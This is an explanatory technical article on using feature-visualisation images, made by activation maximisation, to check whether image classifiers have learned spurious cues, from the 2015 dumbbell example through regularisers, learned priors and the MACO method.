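# Using feature-amplification visualisations to check what a neural network has learned

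## What the check is for and how it began

Feature visualisation is a way of studying an artificial neural network by making images that it responds to strongly. Someone picks a part of a trained image network, a program alters an image step by step so that the chosen part responds more strongly, and a person looks at the result. Using such images to check training goes back to Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog. They reasoned that if the image for "dumbbell" contains something that isn't part of a dumbbell, training may have gone wrong in a way that doesn't show up in the network's test score.

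### How an image classifier works

An image classifier takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for the strength of red, green and blue, and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list. Between the input and the output are layers of units, with 10 to 30 layers in the networks that Mordvintsev and colleagues described. A unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation. A unit can be a single neuron or a channel, which applies the same weights at every position in the image and so produces a map of activations. Roughly, the first layers respond to edges and corners, the middle ones to shapes and parts such as a door or a leaf, and the last ones to entire buildings or trees.

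The final layer turns activations into an answer. Write a₁, a₂, …, aₙ for the activations in the layer just before it. The score for class k, its logit, is then

zₖ = wₖ₁a₁ + wₖ₂a₂ + … + wₖₙaₙ + bₖ

where the w's are the weights for that class and bₖ is a constant. A last step converts all the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest logit wins. In ResNet50, a network that many of the studies use, n is 2,048. A logit is thus a sum of contributions, and nothing in the formula separates what the object contributes from what its surroundings contribute.

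The weights are random at the start of training, and so are the network's answers. A training program feeds in labelled photographs, measures how far the probabilities are from the labels, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this over millions of examples. Nobody specifies what a fork consists of, so training can settle on any set of weights that gets the labels right.

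The labelled photographs usually come from ImageNet. The full collection dates from 2009, when it already held over 3 million images in more than 5,000 categories. But "a model trained on ImageNet" normally means a model trained on the 2012 data from an annual contest, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, by Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), describes the contest's history. The 2012 data cover 1,000 classes of animals, plants, foods, tools and places, including more than 100 breeds of dog. There are over a million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), the organisers gathered the evaluation images by closely following the original process. Whatever often appears beside an object in the training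 photographs will therefore often appear beside it in the test photographs too.

### Why a good test score is not enough

Developers normally test a network on photographs they held back from training. This shows whether the network has merely memorised its examples, but not whether it has learned a rule that works for the wrong reason in both sets of photographs.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on a toy task, telling stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than random guessing on pictures that broke it, because it had learned to go by location rather than shape. At least three rules would have passed the first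 test: go by shape, count white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by location. Testing on more pictures with the same arrangement could not have shown which rule the network was using.

The same can happen with real image collections. Most photographs of cows show grass, and Geirhos and colleagues cite work in which networks failed to recognise a cow on a beach. They also describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The network had learned to tell the hospitals apart, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and could use each hospital's rate of pneumonia to predict fairly well while learning little about the disease.

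Grass and the token are spurious cues. They appear alongside a class in the training images without being part of it, and the network comes to rely on them. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes correlated, spurious and harmful features. A feature is correlated with a class of object if the two often appear together in the world or the dataset, even though the feature also appears without the object. It becomes spurious once the classifier treats it as a sign of the class. It becomes *harmful* if it is enough on its own to make the classifier name the class when no such object is in view. The threshold for harm matters because people also use context, and that isn't considered a defect.

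Neuhaus and colleagues' leading example is the hummingbird. A bird feeder is visible in about 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds, and part of one is visible in another 15%. Several networks label a feeder with no hummingbird as "hummingbird", even when a bee is sitting on it and "bee" is one of the available classes. Hummingbird feeders appear in the training set only under "hummingbird", so a test set with the same mix of pictures has hardly any that could expose this error. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that monitoring test performance cannot reveal it.

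Some cues do affect the score. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so a classifier mislabels many fountains as fireboats. Because the test set includes fountains, these errors lower the score a little, but the score doesn't show what caused them.

A network with high overall accuracy can still label a picture from the cue alone. Neuhaus and colleagues collected photographs that show the cue but not the object, 75 for each of 100 classes. A version of the network ConvNeXt-L that scores 87.0% on ImageNet labelled more than 70% of the handwriting pictures as "quill". They report that all the pictures for "puck", which show ice hockey players but no puck, received the label "puck", and they infer that the puck itself was never learned. The collection contains only pictures that had already misled at least two of four classifiers, so these percentages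 show that the cue can be enough to produce the label, but give little indication of how often handwriting in general would be labelled "quill".

Later studies still find the problem. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports that two classifiers with strong accuracy on a task about glasses rely on different features, including quite distinct spurious ones. *UNBOX* (2026) describes a classifier that identifies daisies by the background vegetation rather than the form of the flower. Language models that accept images also rely on spurious cues. For the tench, a freshwater fish, *SpurLens* (2025) lists docks, reeds and fishing rods among the most influential.

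Testing the network on pictures that break the usual pattern, as Geirhos and colleagues did with the stars and moons, can expose the problem, but only if the tester knows which pattern to break. Geirhos and colleagues knew about the corners because they had put the shapes there themselves. With a million photographs, nobody has a list of everything that happens to appear together, and nobody would think to test feeders without birds before suspecting that feeders might matter. A method that revealed the suspicious feature without a prior guess would fill that gap.

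### The fork and the dumbbell

On 18 June 2015, Mordvintsev and colleagues proposed using their pictures to check what a network has learned. They complained that people understood surprisingly little about why some networks work and others do not. They wrote that training means showing a network many examples in the hope that it will extract what is essential and ignore the rest. A fork, for example, needs a handle and two to four tines, but its colour, size and orientation do not matter. To check that the network has picked out the right features, they suggested looking at an image of what it responds to as a fork.

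To make such an image, they started with random noise and gradually changed it to raise the network's response for the class, while keeping neighbouring pixels correlated, as they are in natural photographs. The post shows results for several classes, and most of the examples are interesting for how recognisable they are. The dumbbell images are different because the four panels show pieces of a muscular arm attached to the distorted but unmistakable dumbbells.

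The authors took this as a sign that the network had failed to isolate the essence of a dumbbell. They suggested that "Maybe it's never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it", and added that visualisation can help correct such mishaps.

"Maybe" is the right word, because the picture is the only evidence. The post doesn't say how many training photographs of dumbbells included an arm, and it reports no test of the network on dumbbells lying on a gym floor or on arms without dumbbells. It also doesn't describe adding armless dumbbells to the training set, retraining, and making the picture again. Nor does it say how many classes were examined before this one, so readers can't tell how often the method finds a problem. These omissions are understandable in a short blog post meant to introduce a technique, but they leave the best-known example of the check as a diagnosis that the post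 did not confirm.

The missing tests matter because several different networks could have produced the same picture. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a dumbbell adds 6 points to the score, or logit, for "dumbbell" and a forearm adds 3. An image altered to raise that score will tend to acquire both. A photograph of a dumbbell alone scores 6. If the strongest rival class scores 4 on that photograph, the network classifies it correctly without the arm. If the rival scores 7, the network gets it wrong, but would have got it right with an arm in the frame. The altered image is the same in both cases, and shows at most that an arm adds to the score. Other images are needed to test whether the network can recognise a dumbbell without an arm, and whether it would classify an arm alone as a dumbbell.

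Later work gives the suspicion some support. Neuhaus and colleagues gathered pictures of a cue without its object for 100 classes, including "dumbbell", for which the pictures show athletes without dumbbells. However, their work concerns other networks, and the most direct test of the 2015 explanation would use pictures of dumbbells without arms.

### Two procedures in one post

The post is better known for its other pictures, in which clouds turn into birds and dogs. A second procedure produced these, and the difference between the two procedures matters to anyone running a check.

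The second procedure doesn't require a person to name a class, as the dumbbell example did. Instead, a person picks a layer of the network, and the program alters an existing photograph to strengthen whatever that layer already detects in it. If part of a cloud weakly activates units that respond to birds, the program makes it look slightly more like a bird. This activates the units more strongly on the next pass, and after enough passes a detailed bird appears in the sky. Low layers produce strokes and simple ornament, while high layers produce whole objects, often hybrids given names such as "Pig-Snail" and "Dog-Fish". Two weeks later, *DeepDream* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a follow-up post with example code, gave the procedure the name it is now known by.

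The first procedure is a much better diagnostic than the second, because someone who asks for a dumbbell knows what one looks like and can judge the result. There is no correct version of a sky full of dogs to compare the second procedure's output with. That output carries some information about training, since the network had learned mostly from pictures of animals, but Mordvintsev and colleagues noted that the starting photograph also shapes it. Horizons tend to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects. They claimed only that this procedure gives a qualitative sense of how abstract a given layer is. The case for a check on what a network has learned therefore rests mainly on the first procedure, and on its extension from named classes to single units inside the network.

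Both procedures had precedents, and the 2015 post cites four earlier works. In the same month as the post, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) presented a free tool that produced images for features at every layer, with new constraints to make the images easier to recognise. The Google post added a plain statement that people could use such images to find a network's mistakes and then correct its training.

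The phrase "check what the network has learned during training", in their closing list of uses, could mean inspecting the finished network, as happened with the dumbbells, or inspecting copies saved during training to watch features form. Both are possible because making the image requires only a fixed set of weights, which any saved copy has. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) followed individual features through training by a different method, tracing the strongest responses to real photographs back to the pixels behind them. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) tracked features across saved copies of vision transformers, a newer type of network that handles an image as a series of patches. Some features settled in one layer, some spread across several, and some moved from one layer to another. Someone who inspects a network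 halfway through training may therefore find a feature in a layer where it will not stay, but can still change the training data before the remaining computing time is used.

Whether the network is finished or a saved copy, it is unclear what one can conclude about it from a picture that looks wrong or right. The arm in the dumbbell picture might reflect a fault that will cause errors, a harmless use of context, or something about how the program made the picture. A dumbbell with no arm would have been reassuring but not conclusive, because an image that activates a unit or class need not show everything that can activate it.

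## How an image is optimised to excite part of a network

An arm in a picture of a dumbbell may come from the network or from the program that drew the picture, so interpreting the picture requires knowing how the program works. The program uses a technique called activation maximisation, which works like training except that it keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image instead.

### Climbing the gradient

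Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wanted to know what units beyond the first layer respond to. One option was to collect the real images that activate a unit most, its dataset examples. But someone then has to decide how many to keep and work out what they have in common, and often only part of each image matters. Erhan and colleagues saw no need to search only among real images, so they looked for the best image of any kind:

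x* = arg max f(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here f(x) is the unit's activation for image x, and "arg max" means the image that gives the highest activation. ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and the condition fixes it at ρ. Without a limit like this there might be no best image, since increasing every pixel value could raise the activation forever. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) credits Erhan and colleagues with introducing the problem under the name activation maximisation.

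Nobody can try every possible image, so the program improves one image gradually:

1. Load the trained network and leave its weights alone.
2. Choose a target, such as the logit for "dumbbell".
3. Take a starting image, usually random noise.
4. Run the image through the network and compute the target's activation.
5. Compute the gradient, which gives, for each number in the image, how fast the activation would rise if that number rose.
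6. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
7. Apply any limits on the image, and go back to step 4.

An image of 227 by 227 pixels contains 154,587 numbers. Step 5 still takes little computation, because backpropagation finds all the slopes in one pass backwards through the layers. Training uses the same algorithm to compute the weight changes.

Many later versions replace the fixed size with a penalty R(x) that grows as the image becomes less acceptable. The program then maximises f(x) − R(x), and each step is

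x ← x + η∇(f(x) − R(x))

where ∇ stands for the gradient and η is the step size.

In a made-up example, an image consists of only two numbers, the amount of dumbbell, d, and the amount of arm, a. A unit's activation is 4d + 3a and the penalty is 0.5(d² + a²). The slope of the activation minus the penalty is 4 − d for the dumbbell and 3 − a for the arm. Starting from zero with steps of size 0.1, the first step leads to (0.4, 0.3) and the second to (0.76, 0.57). The image approaches (4, 3), where both slopes are zero, and reaches about (3.98, 2.98) after 50 steps.

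The arm therefore appears in the image in proportion to its weight. Erhan and colleagues point out that the same holds for real first-layer units, which add up weighted pixel values, so the best image is a scaled copy of the weights. If the unit were 4d + 0.2a, the arm would still be in the finished image, but at a twentieth of the dumbbell's strength, and a person might well miss it.

The activation of a deeper unit has many separate peaks in the space of possible images, because it is not a simple sum of pixel values. The optimisation stops at whichever peak it reaches first.

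### Choosing what to maximise

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to classifiers like the one in the dumbbell example. Each output of their trained network corresponded to one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so they could optimise an image for a chosen class directly. They started from an image of zeros, adjusted it to increase the class's logit minus a penalty on large pixel values, and added the average training image to the result.

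They chose the logit over the probability for a reason that is easy to check. The probability of class k is

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

If "dumbbell" has a logit of 5 and its only rival has a logit of 4, the probability of "dumbbell" is 73%. Lowering the rival's logit to 0 raises that probability to 99%, although the image contains no more evidence of a dumbbell than before. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising the probability and got less distinct pictures. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better pictures by maximising logits, but they were less sure why. The probability may be harder to maximise.

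The logit also has a weakness as a check, because only the differences between logits affect the network's answer. If an arm adds 3 points to both "dumbbell" and "barbell", it doesn't help the network choose between them, yet arms may appear in the pictures for both. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) still uses the logit as its target when visualising networks that classify tissue samples, including one with nine tissue classes.

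Inside the network, the program can target one neuron at one position or a whole channel. For a neuron, the pattern that excites it appears in the part of the image that feeds into it. For a channel, the program adds up activations across all positions, so a pattern raises the total wherever it appears, and the image tends to fill with copies. Olah and colleagues used channels for most of their pictures.

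These targets can reveal features that no class label names. ImageNet has no class for faces, but in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues found a channel that responds to both human and animal faces. A picture of a unit doesn't show which classes depend on it, but if the unit is in the last layer before the logits, its weights do. If a unit's picture showed forearms and the unit had a large weight for "dumbbell", that would be a good reason to test the network on dumbbells without arms.

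A network may also spread a feature over many units. The feature can then correspond to a direction in the space of a layer's activations, given by a vector v that holds each unit's share. The program can maximise the dot product of v and the activations, which is the sum of each unit's activation multiplied by its entry in v. Or it can maximise the cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the magnitudes of both vectors and so measures only how closely their directions match.

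The dot product and cosine similarity can rank images differently. Suppose v is (1, 0). An image that produces activations of (10, 10) scores 10 by dot product and 0.71 by cosine similarity, while one that produces (3, 0) scores 3 and 1. The first image has the higher dot product even though it excites an irrelevant second unit just as strongly.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) uses cosine similarity to visualise directions that represent concepts such as "boat" and "horse". *SALVE* (2025) applies activation maximisation to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It is hard to know which directions to try. Olah and colleagues found that random directions often gave interpretable images, but less often than single units did, and said they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions.

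DeepDream maximises the sum of the squared activations in a whole layer. The gradient of a squared activation is twice the activation times the activation's own gradient, so a unit at 10 counts ten times as much in the next step as a unit at 1. Squaring therefore strengthens the features the layer already detects, which is how a faint resemblance in a cloud grew into a bird in the 2015 pictures.

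The example code also works at several sizes. *Deep Dream* (fchollet, 2016), a tutorial for the Keras software library, shrinks a photograph of 640 by 960 pixels to 326 by 489, takes 20 steps, enlarges the result to 457 by 685, takes 20 more, and finishes with 20 at full size. At each size, the program adds back the detail of the original photograph that shrinking had removed. A unit covers a fixed number of pixels, so it covers more of the scene when the image is small. The early rounds can therefore draw large shapes, and the later ones fill in detail. Google's notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, also shifts the image at random before each step and evens out the size of the steps.

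Mordvintsev and colleagues then fed the output back in as the next input, zooming in a little each time. They could start this loop from noise, which removes the influence of a starting photograph. The resulting image still mixes the effects of all of a layer's units.

**Caricatures.** Another target is used to show what a layer has kept of a photograph. The program records the layer's activations for the photograph, U, and then alters a new image until its activations, V, point in the same direction. *adv example caricatures*, a blog post with code, multiplies the cosine similarity of U and V by a power of their dot product. The cosine similarity keeps the direction right and the dot product rewards larger activations, so the new image exaggerates whatever the layer responds to in the photograph. Feature inversion is a related target that matches given activations without exaggerating them.

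A caricature could help explain a particular mistake. If a network labels a photograph of a bare forearm "dumbbell", the caricature might show which parts of the photograph a late layer emphasises. But it covers only one photograph, and *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* notes that all pictures of a single input's activations have this limit. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) used deliberately abnormal networks to test a separate question, whether visualisations can reveal that a network is faulty at all.

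### Why the bare procedure draws noise

If the image is not constrained, optimisation raises the activation but produces a useless picture. Olah and colleagues found that the image fills with fine, meaningless patterns even when the step size is well chosen. These patterns are high-frequency: they change sharply from one pixel to the next, while most of a natural photograph changes gradually. If the program runs for long enough, some of what the unit detects tends to appear too, but the noise dominates. More recently, *Probing the Probes* reported the same problem for directions, and Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) reported it for optimisation on raw pixels in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*.

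Tiny changes can raise the activation a lot, partly because an image has so many pixels. For small changes, the rise is roughly the change in each number times its slope, added up over the whole image. Suppose the slopes average 0.01 in size and the program shifts each of 154,587 numbers by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation. The activation rises by about 15, though no pixel has changed enough for a person to notice. Nothing in the objective favours one large, recognisable change over many tiny ones. Small changes add up in the same way in adversarial examples, which are photographs altered slightly so that a network gives the wrong label.

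That doesn't explain why the changes form fine patterns. Olah and colleagues think an important part of the cause is the way networks shrink their activation maps between layers. In a simplified case, a filter three pixels wide moves along a row two pixels at a time. It covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so it covers pixels 3 and 5 twice but pixel 4 only once. If the filter's weights are equal, the slopes alternate between large and small along the row, and in two dimensions they form a checkerboard. Each optimisation step then adds a faint checkerboard to the image.

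Yosinski and colleagues offered another hypothesis. In the first layer of the networks they examined, the five edge filters for the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, while the five for the finest averaged 5.4. To make use of both, a unit in the second layer may need much larger weights on the fine filters. Those weights would then multiply the slopes on the way back to the pixels, so fine patterns would receive the biggest changes. They called this explanation tentative, and two years later Olah and colleagues still didn't claim a full one.

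### What each remedy does

The remedies are called regularisers, or priors when they build in an assumption about natural images. Each one suppresses some kinds of image, which can affect what a check finds.

**Limiting size.** Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after every step to the average size of their training images. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted λ‖x‖² from the score being maximised, which removes a fixed fraction of every pixel value at each step. The penalty in the dumbbell example likewise removes a tenth of d and a tenth of a at each step of size 0.1. Limiting size prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating the picture, but it doesn't discourage fine patterns. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has the same sum of squares as one with values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1.

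The **total variation** penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is 5 for the first of those rows, which flickers, and 1 for the second, which has a clean edge, so it favours the clean edge. A gradual ramp from 0 to 1 also has a total variation of 1. The penalty therefore penalises a sharp edge no more than a soft one, so it leaves edges sharper than blurring does.

Yosinski and colleagues blurred the image every few steps. Blurring turns pixels that alternate between 0 and 1 into an almost even grey, but it also turns a clean edge into a ramp. They combined blurring with a size penalty and with clipping, which sets the pixels with the smallest values, or the smallest contributions to the activation, to zero. Clipping is used to clean up the background, because changing almost any pixel affects the activation, and so areas away from the main object also fill with patterns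 that raise it slightly.

Clipping removes the pixels that contribute least, so it could hide a spurious cue. One of the four settings that Yosinski and colleagues recommended removes 90% of the pixels. If an arm contributes less per pixel than a dumbbell does, clipping may erase the arm from the picture even though the network still uses it.

They chose the settings by trying 300 random combinations, looking at the pictures, and keeping four that gave recognisable results in different styles. The four combinations produce noticeably different pictures for "gorilla" from the same network, ranging from dense texture to sparse outlines. Choosing by eye is reasonable for making clear pictures, but when the pictures are used to check what a network has learned, the person choosing may prefer settings that show the object they expected.

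**Random shifts, rotations and rescaling.** Before each step, the program moves the image by a few pixels, turns it slightly or changes its size. Moving a pattern that alternates with every pixel by one pixel reverses it, so it tends to lose at one step what it gained at another. The same shift leaves the shape of an object such as a dumbbell intact. Olah and colleagues trace the random shifts to Mordvintsev's work in 2015, and their own 2017 recipe uses mild changes. At each of 2,560 steps, they add a border of 16 pixels, shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, shift it again by up to 8 pixels and cut off the border.

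Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones that change with every pixel. In **Fourier parameterisation**, the program adjusts the amount of each wave instead of adjusting pixels directly. The amounts are scaled so that broad waves change faster than fine ones. Each wave affects many pixels together, so coherent shapes form early. Olah and colleagues treated colour in a similar way, removing the correlations between red, green and blue.

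Unlike a penalty, this remedy leaves the objective unchanged and alters only the route to the top, which matters when the program stops before getting there. In the two-number example, suppose the program stores the arm as a number b, with a = 0.1b, and climbs on d and b. The best image is still (4, 3), but the arm now grows a hundred times more slowly, and after 50 steps the image has reached about (3.98, 0.15). Someone who stopped there would conclude that the unit responds to dumbbells alone. Similarly, slowing down the fine waves could make a picture understate a cue that consists of fine texture, such as fur or handwriting. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their version only speeds up the climb or also leads to different peaks, partly because their runs were still improving when they ended.

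The 2017 combination of waves and random movements is still in use. Zhu and Cangelosi applied it, with 1,000 steps, to three convolutional networks and one vision transformer. For "ladybug", all four networks produced red and black spots, though the transformer's pictures were more diffuse. *SALVE* still uses the older penalties on size and total variation, along with random transformations. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-designed limits like these may introduce biases from outside the network. Priors learned from photographs give more realistic pictures but make it even harder to tell what came from the network.

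### Units with several peaks

Even a perfect remedy for noise would leave a problem, because the unit itself can respond to more than one thing. If we keep the same two-number image and penalty but change the unit's activation to max(4d, 3a), either a dumbbell alone or an arm alone excites it.

If the optimisation starts at (0.1, 0.1), the dumbbell term is 0.4 and the arm term is 0.3, so only the dumbbell affects the activation. The gradient raises d, the penalty shrinks a, and the image ends at (4, 0), a dumbbell with no arm. If it starts at (0.1, 0.2), the arm term is larger, at 0.6 against 0.4, and the image ends at (0, 3), an arm with no dumbbell. Both are correct pictures of the same unit, but someone who made only the first would see a dumbbell and approve a unit that also responds to arms alone.

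Starting the optimisation several times improves the chance of finding the arm, but doesn't guarantee it. If d and a each begin at a random value between 0 and 1, three starts in eight lead to the arm, so five starts would all miss it about one time in ten. If the arm is a weaker cue, as in max(4d, a), only one start in eight leads to it, and five starts would all miss it about half the time.

Which results are kept also matters. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts for each unit and kept the image with the highest activation. In the example, that rule would always discard the arm (activation 9) in favour of the dumbbell (activation 16). The rule lost them little in their own experiments, because most starts led to roughly the same pattern. But their images were only 28 by 28 pixels for handwritten digits and 12 by 12 for patches of natural scenes. With patches of 20 by 20, there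 was no longer a single best image, and they suspected that the method had worked only because the smaller images were so simple.

Units in large networks often respond to several kinds of image, which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, call the facets of a unit. For example, the output for "grocery store" has to respond both to rows of fruit and to a shopfront seen from the car park. When optimisation starts from noise, nothing makes the whole image show the same facet, so different areas may come to show different ones, producing a jumble.

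They solved this by choosing the starting images deliberately. They grouped the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class into ten clusters by their activations in a late layer. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest its centre and started the optimisation from that blurred average. For "grocery store", this gave separate pictures of produce, a scene with a cashier and the front of the shop.

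They also tested what happens between two facets by starting from blends of two photographs of the same class. The climb usually ended in one facet or the other and seldom in a mixture, much as it does with max(4d, 3a). For the class "reel" (a fishing reel), some starting photographs showed a fish, and from those the program drew more fish without adding reels. Fish are evidently a spurious cue that raises the "reel" logit, but other starts for the same class produced close-ups of a reel that gave no sign of this.

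A program that starts from clusters of photographs can only begin from kinds of image that someone has collected. Olah and colleagues proposed a method that does not need these clusters. The program optimises several images at once, with a diversity term that lowers the objective when the images resemble each other. To compare two images, they recorded for each image how strongly each pair of channels was active at the same positions, then took the cosine similarity of the two records.

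In the two-number example, the program can alter two images together, keeping d and a non-negative, and subtract c times the images' cosine similarity from their total score. For the unit max(4d, 3a), two dumbbells score 16 − c after the size penalty, and a dumbbell and an arm score 12.5. The mixed pair therefore scores higher when c is above 3.5, although the optimisation still has to find it. For the first unit, 4d + 3a, two identical images of a dumbbell with an arm score 25 − c, and splitting them into a dumbbell and an arm again gives 12.5. If c is above 12.5, the split pair scores higher, and the pictures will look as if the unit has two facets when it only adds its inputs. Nobody knows the right value of c for a real unit in advance. Olah and colleagues saw a related problem when the pressure to make images different sometimes introduced unrelated details, such as eyes.

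The diversity term can correct a mistaken interpretation of a unit. Without it, the picture for one unit showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the tops of dogs' heads. With it, some pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur seemed the better guess. The dataset examples supported this and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. For another unit, the term produced pictures of cats, foxes and cars. This unit is polysemantic, meaning it responds to unrelated things, and a single picture could completely hide one of them.

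Neither method guarantees that every facet will appear. Nguyen and colleagues optimised images for one hidden unit, starting once from an image of a white photocopier and once from an image of a truck, and both runs produced a yellow dog. They set the number of clusters by hand and left open how to find out how many facets a unit has.

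## How assumptions about natural images shape the picture

A prior has to exclude most possible images, because most are noise. If it excludes too few, the picture is unreadable, but if it excludes too many, the picture may contain details that come from the prior and that the network never learned. For a check on training, such details are worse than an unreadable picture because they can mislead people about what the network has learned.

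The two-number image, with d for the amount of dumbbell and a for the amount of arm, shows how this happens. If a unit's activation is 4d, it ignores arms, and optimising with only the size penalty 0.5(d² + a²) gives (4, 0), a dumbbell with no arm. If we add a prior that comes from photographs of dumbbells in people's hands and allows only images with a = 0.75d, the best image becomes (2.56, 1.92), which has a conspicuous arm. Under the same prior and penalty, the unit 4d + 3a, which does respond to arms, gives (4, 3). The two pictures differ only in contrast, so a viewer can't tell from them which unit responds to arms.

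A prior can also hide a cue that the network uses. If the prior allows only dumbbells on a plain background, a is always 0, so the picture for 4d + 3a shows only a dumbbell.

### Whether the arm came from the classifier

For the 2015 dumbbell picture, Mordvintsev and colleagues assumed only that neighbouring pixels are correlated. That assumption can smooth an arm but contains no information about what an arm looks like, so the arm's shape must have come from the classifier. This reasoning doesn't work for a prior learned from photographs, especially those the classifier was trained on. If ImageNet's dumbbells usually come with arms, the prior and the classifier may both have learned the pairing.

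One way to test whether the prior adds the arm to a dumbbell picture is to train a second classifier on photographs of dumbbells without arms in them and make its picture with the same prior. If the arm is still there, the prior is probably supplying it. Keeping the classifier and changing the prior takes less work. If the arm appears both with a simple smoothness penalty and with a prior learned from photographs without people, it probably doesn't come from either prior.

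### Searching through an image generator

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a learned prior and then tested it by changing the network. Their program alters a code rather than pixels. The code is a list of numbers that a second network, the generator, turns into an image. The generator had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from their activations in a late layer of a classifier called CaffeNet. As it trained, a third network learned to distinguish the reconstructions from real photographs, and the generator learned to produce reconstructions that this network would classify as real.

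If G(y) is the image for code y and f is the target unit's activation, the program maximises

f(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

with λ = 0.005. The gradient runs back from the unit to the image, then through the generator to the code. The program also keeps each number in the code within a range based on real photographs. The results were far more realistic than earlier pictures, but Nguyen and colleagues had chosen the settings that gave the best-looking images, and they found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a unit and how recognisable it was.

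To test whether the pictures reflected the classifier or the generator that produced them, researchers trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered ones. They cut the altered photographs into quarters and shuffled them for one classifier, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the photographs for the third. The pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out details, while those for the ordinary classes often looked normal. These alterations must have come from the classifiers, because the generator was the same throughout and had learned from unaltered photographs.

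Another experiment examined five classes, including "school bus", whose pictures seldom showed the whole object in a typical view. Only 2% of the school bus photographs showed such a view. When the researchers moved these photographs into a separate class and trained a new classifier, the picture for that class showed an entire bus with wheels and windows.

This is good evidence that the generator doesn't determine layout, colour or sharpness. It is weaker evidence about arms, because none of these experiments separated an object from something that usually accompanies it. Nguyen and colleagues argue that grass in the picture for "lawn mower" makes it more likely that the unit responds to grass. But the generator was also trained on ImageNet, so it could have learned that lawn mowers stand on grass.

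Changes over time are easier to interpret. In one experiment, pictures were made from copies of CaffeNet saved every 10,000 training steps. Early on, "swimming trunks" produced people against a blue ocean, and by about step 300,000 it produced the garment. The generator stayed the same throughout, so the shift reflects a change in the classifier. Someone checking a network during training could use a fixed prior to track such changes, even without knowing exactly what it adds.

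The generator was less useful on other architectures. The pictures were worse for GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network, and even worse for a 50-layer ResNet, although both classify ImageNet well. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that these networks differ too much from CaffeNet, or that the gradient degrades as it passes through so many layers. Training a new generator for every network would take a lot of computation.

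### Why newer networks defeated the old recipes

Hand-designed priors also worked poorly on newer networks. The 2017 recipe, which adjusts waves and moves the image at random, worked on networks such as VGG, an older convolutional design. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that it fails on modern ones however many random changes the program makes. They used the recipe to make ten pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes from a vision transformer, and found that the pictures had much more energy in the fine waves than ImageNet photographs do. They did not find this with VGG or the even older LeNet.

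Fel and colleagues suspect that in very deep networks the recipe doesn't favour broad waves strongly enough, so fine waves eventually dominate. Vision transformers also lack the small local filters of convolutional networks, and any patch of the image can affect any other from the first layer. Zhu and Cangelosi think this is why their transformer's pictures had no clear outlines. In its first two layers they found fine dots, lines and stripes resembling a pixel grid. Their pictures for whole classes were still recognisable, so "fails" may be too strong a word to apply to every transformer.

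### Fixing the amount of each wave

Fel and colleagues responded with a method called MACO, which fixes the magnitude of each wave in the image. A wave's magnitude is its strength, and its phase is the position of its crests. For example, cos x + cos 2x reaches a peak of 2 at x = 0, where the two waves' crests coincide. Shifting the second wave by half a cycle gives cos x − cos 2x, which peaks at only 1.125 and falls to −2 at x = π. The shift replaces a bright spot at x = 0 with a dark one at x = π without changing either magnitude.

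MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a collection of natural images and optimises only the phases:

φ* = arg max f(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)))

where r holds the fixed magnitudes, φ the phases, and F⁻¹ adds the waves up into an image. Before each of 256 steps, the program adds a little random noise and crops the image, to about a quarter of its area on average. Fine patterns can't take over, because the image can never contain more fine detail than an average photograph.

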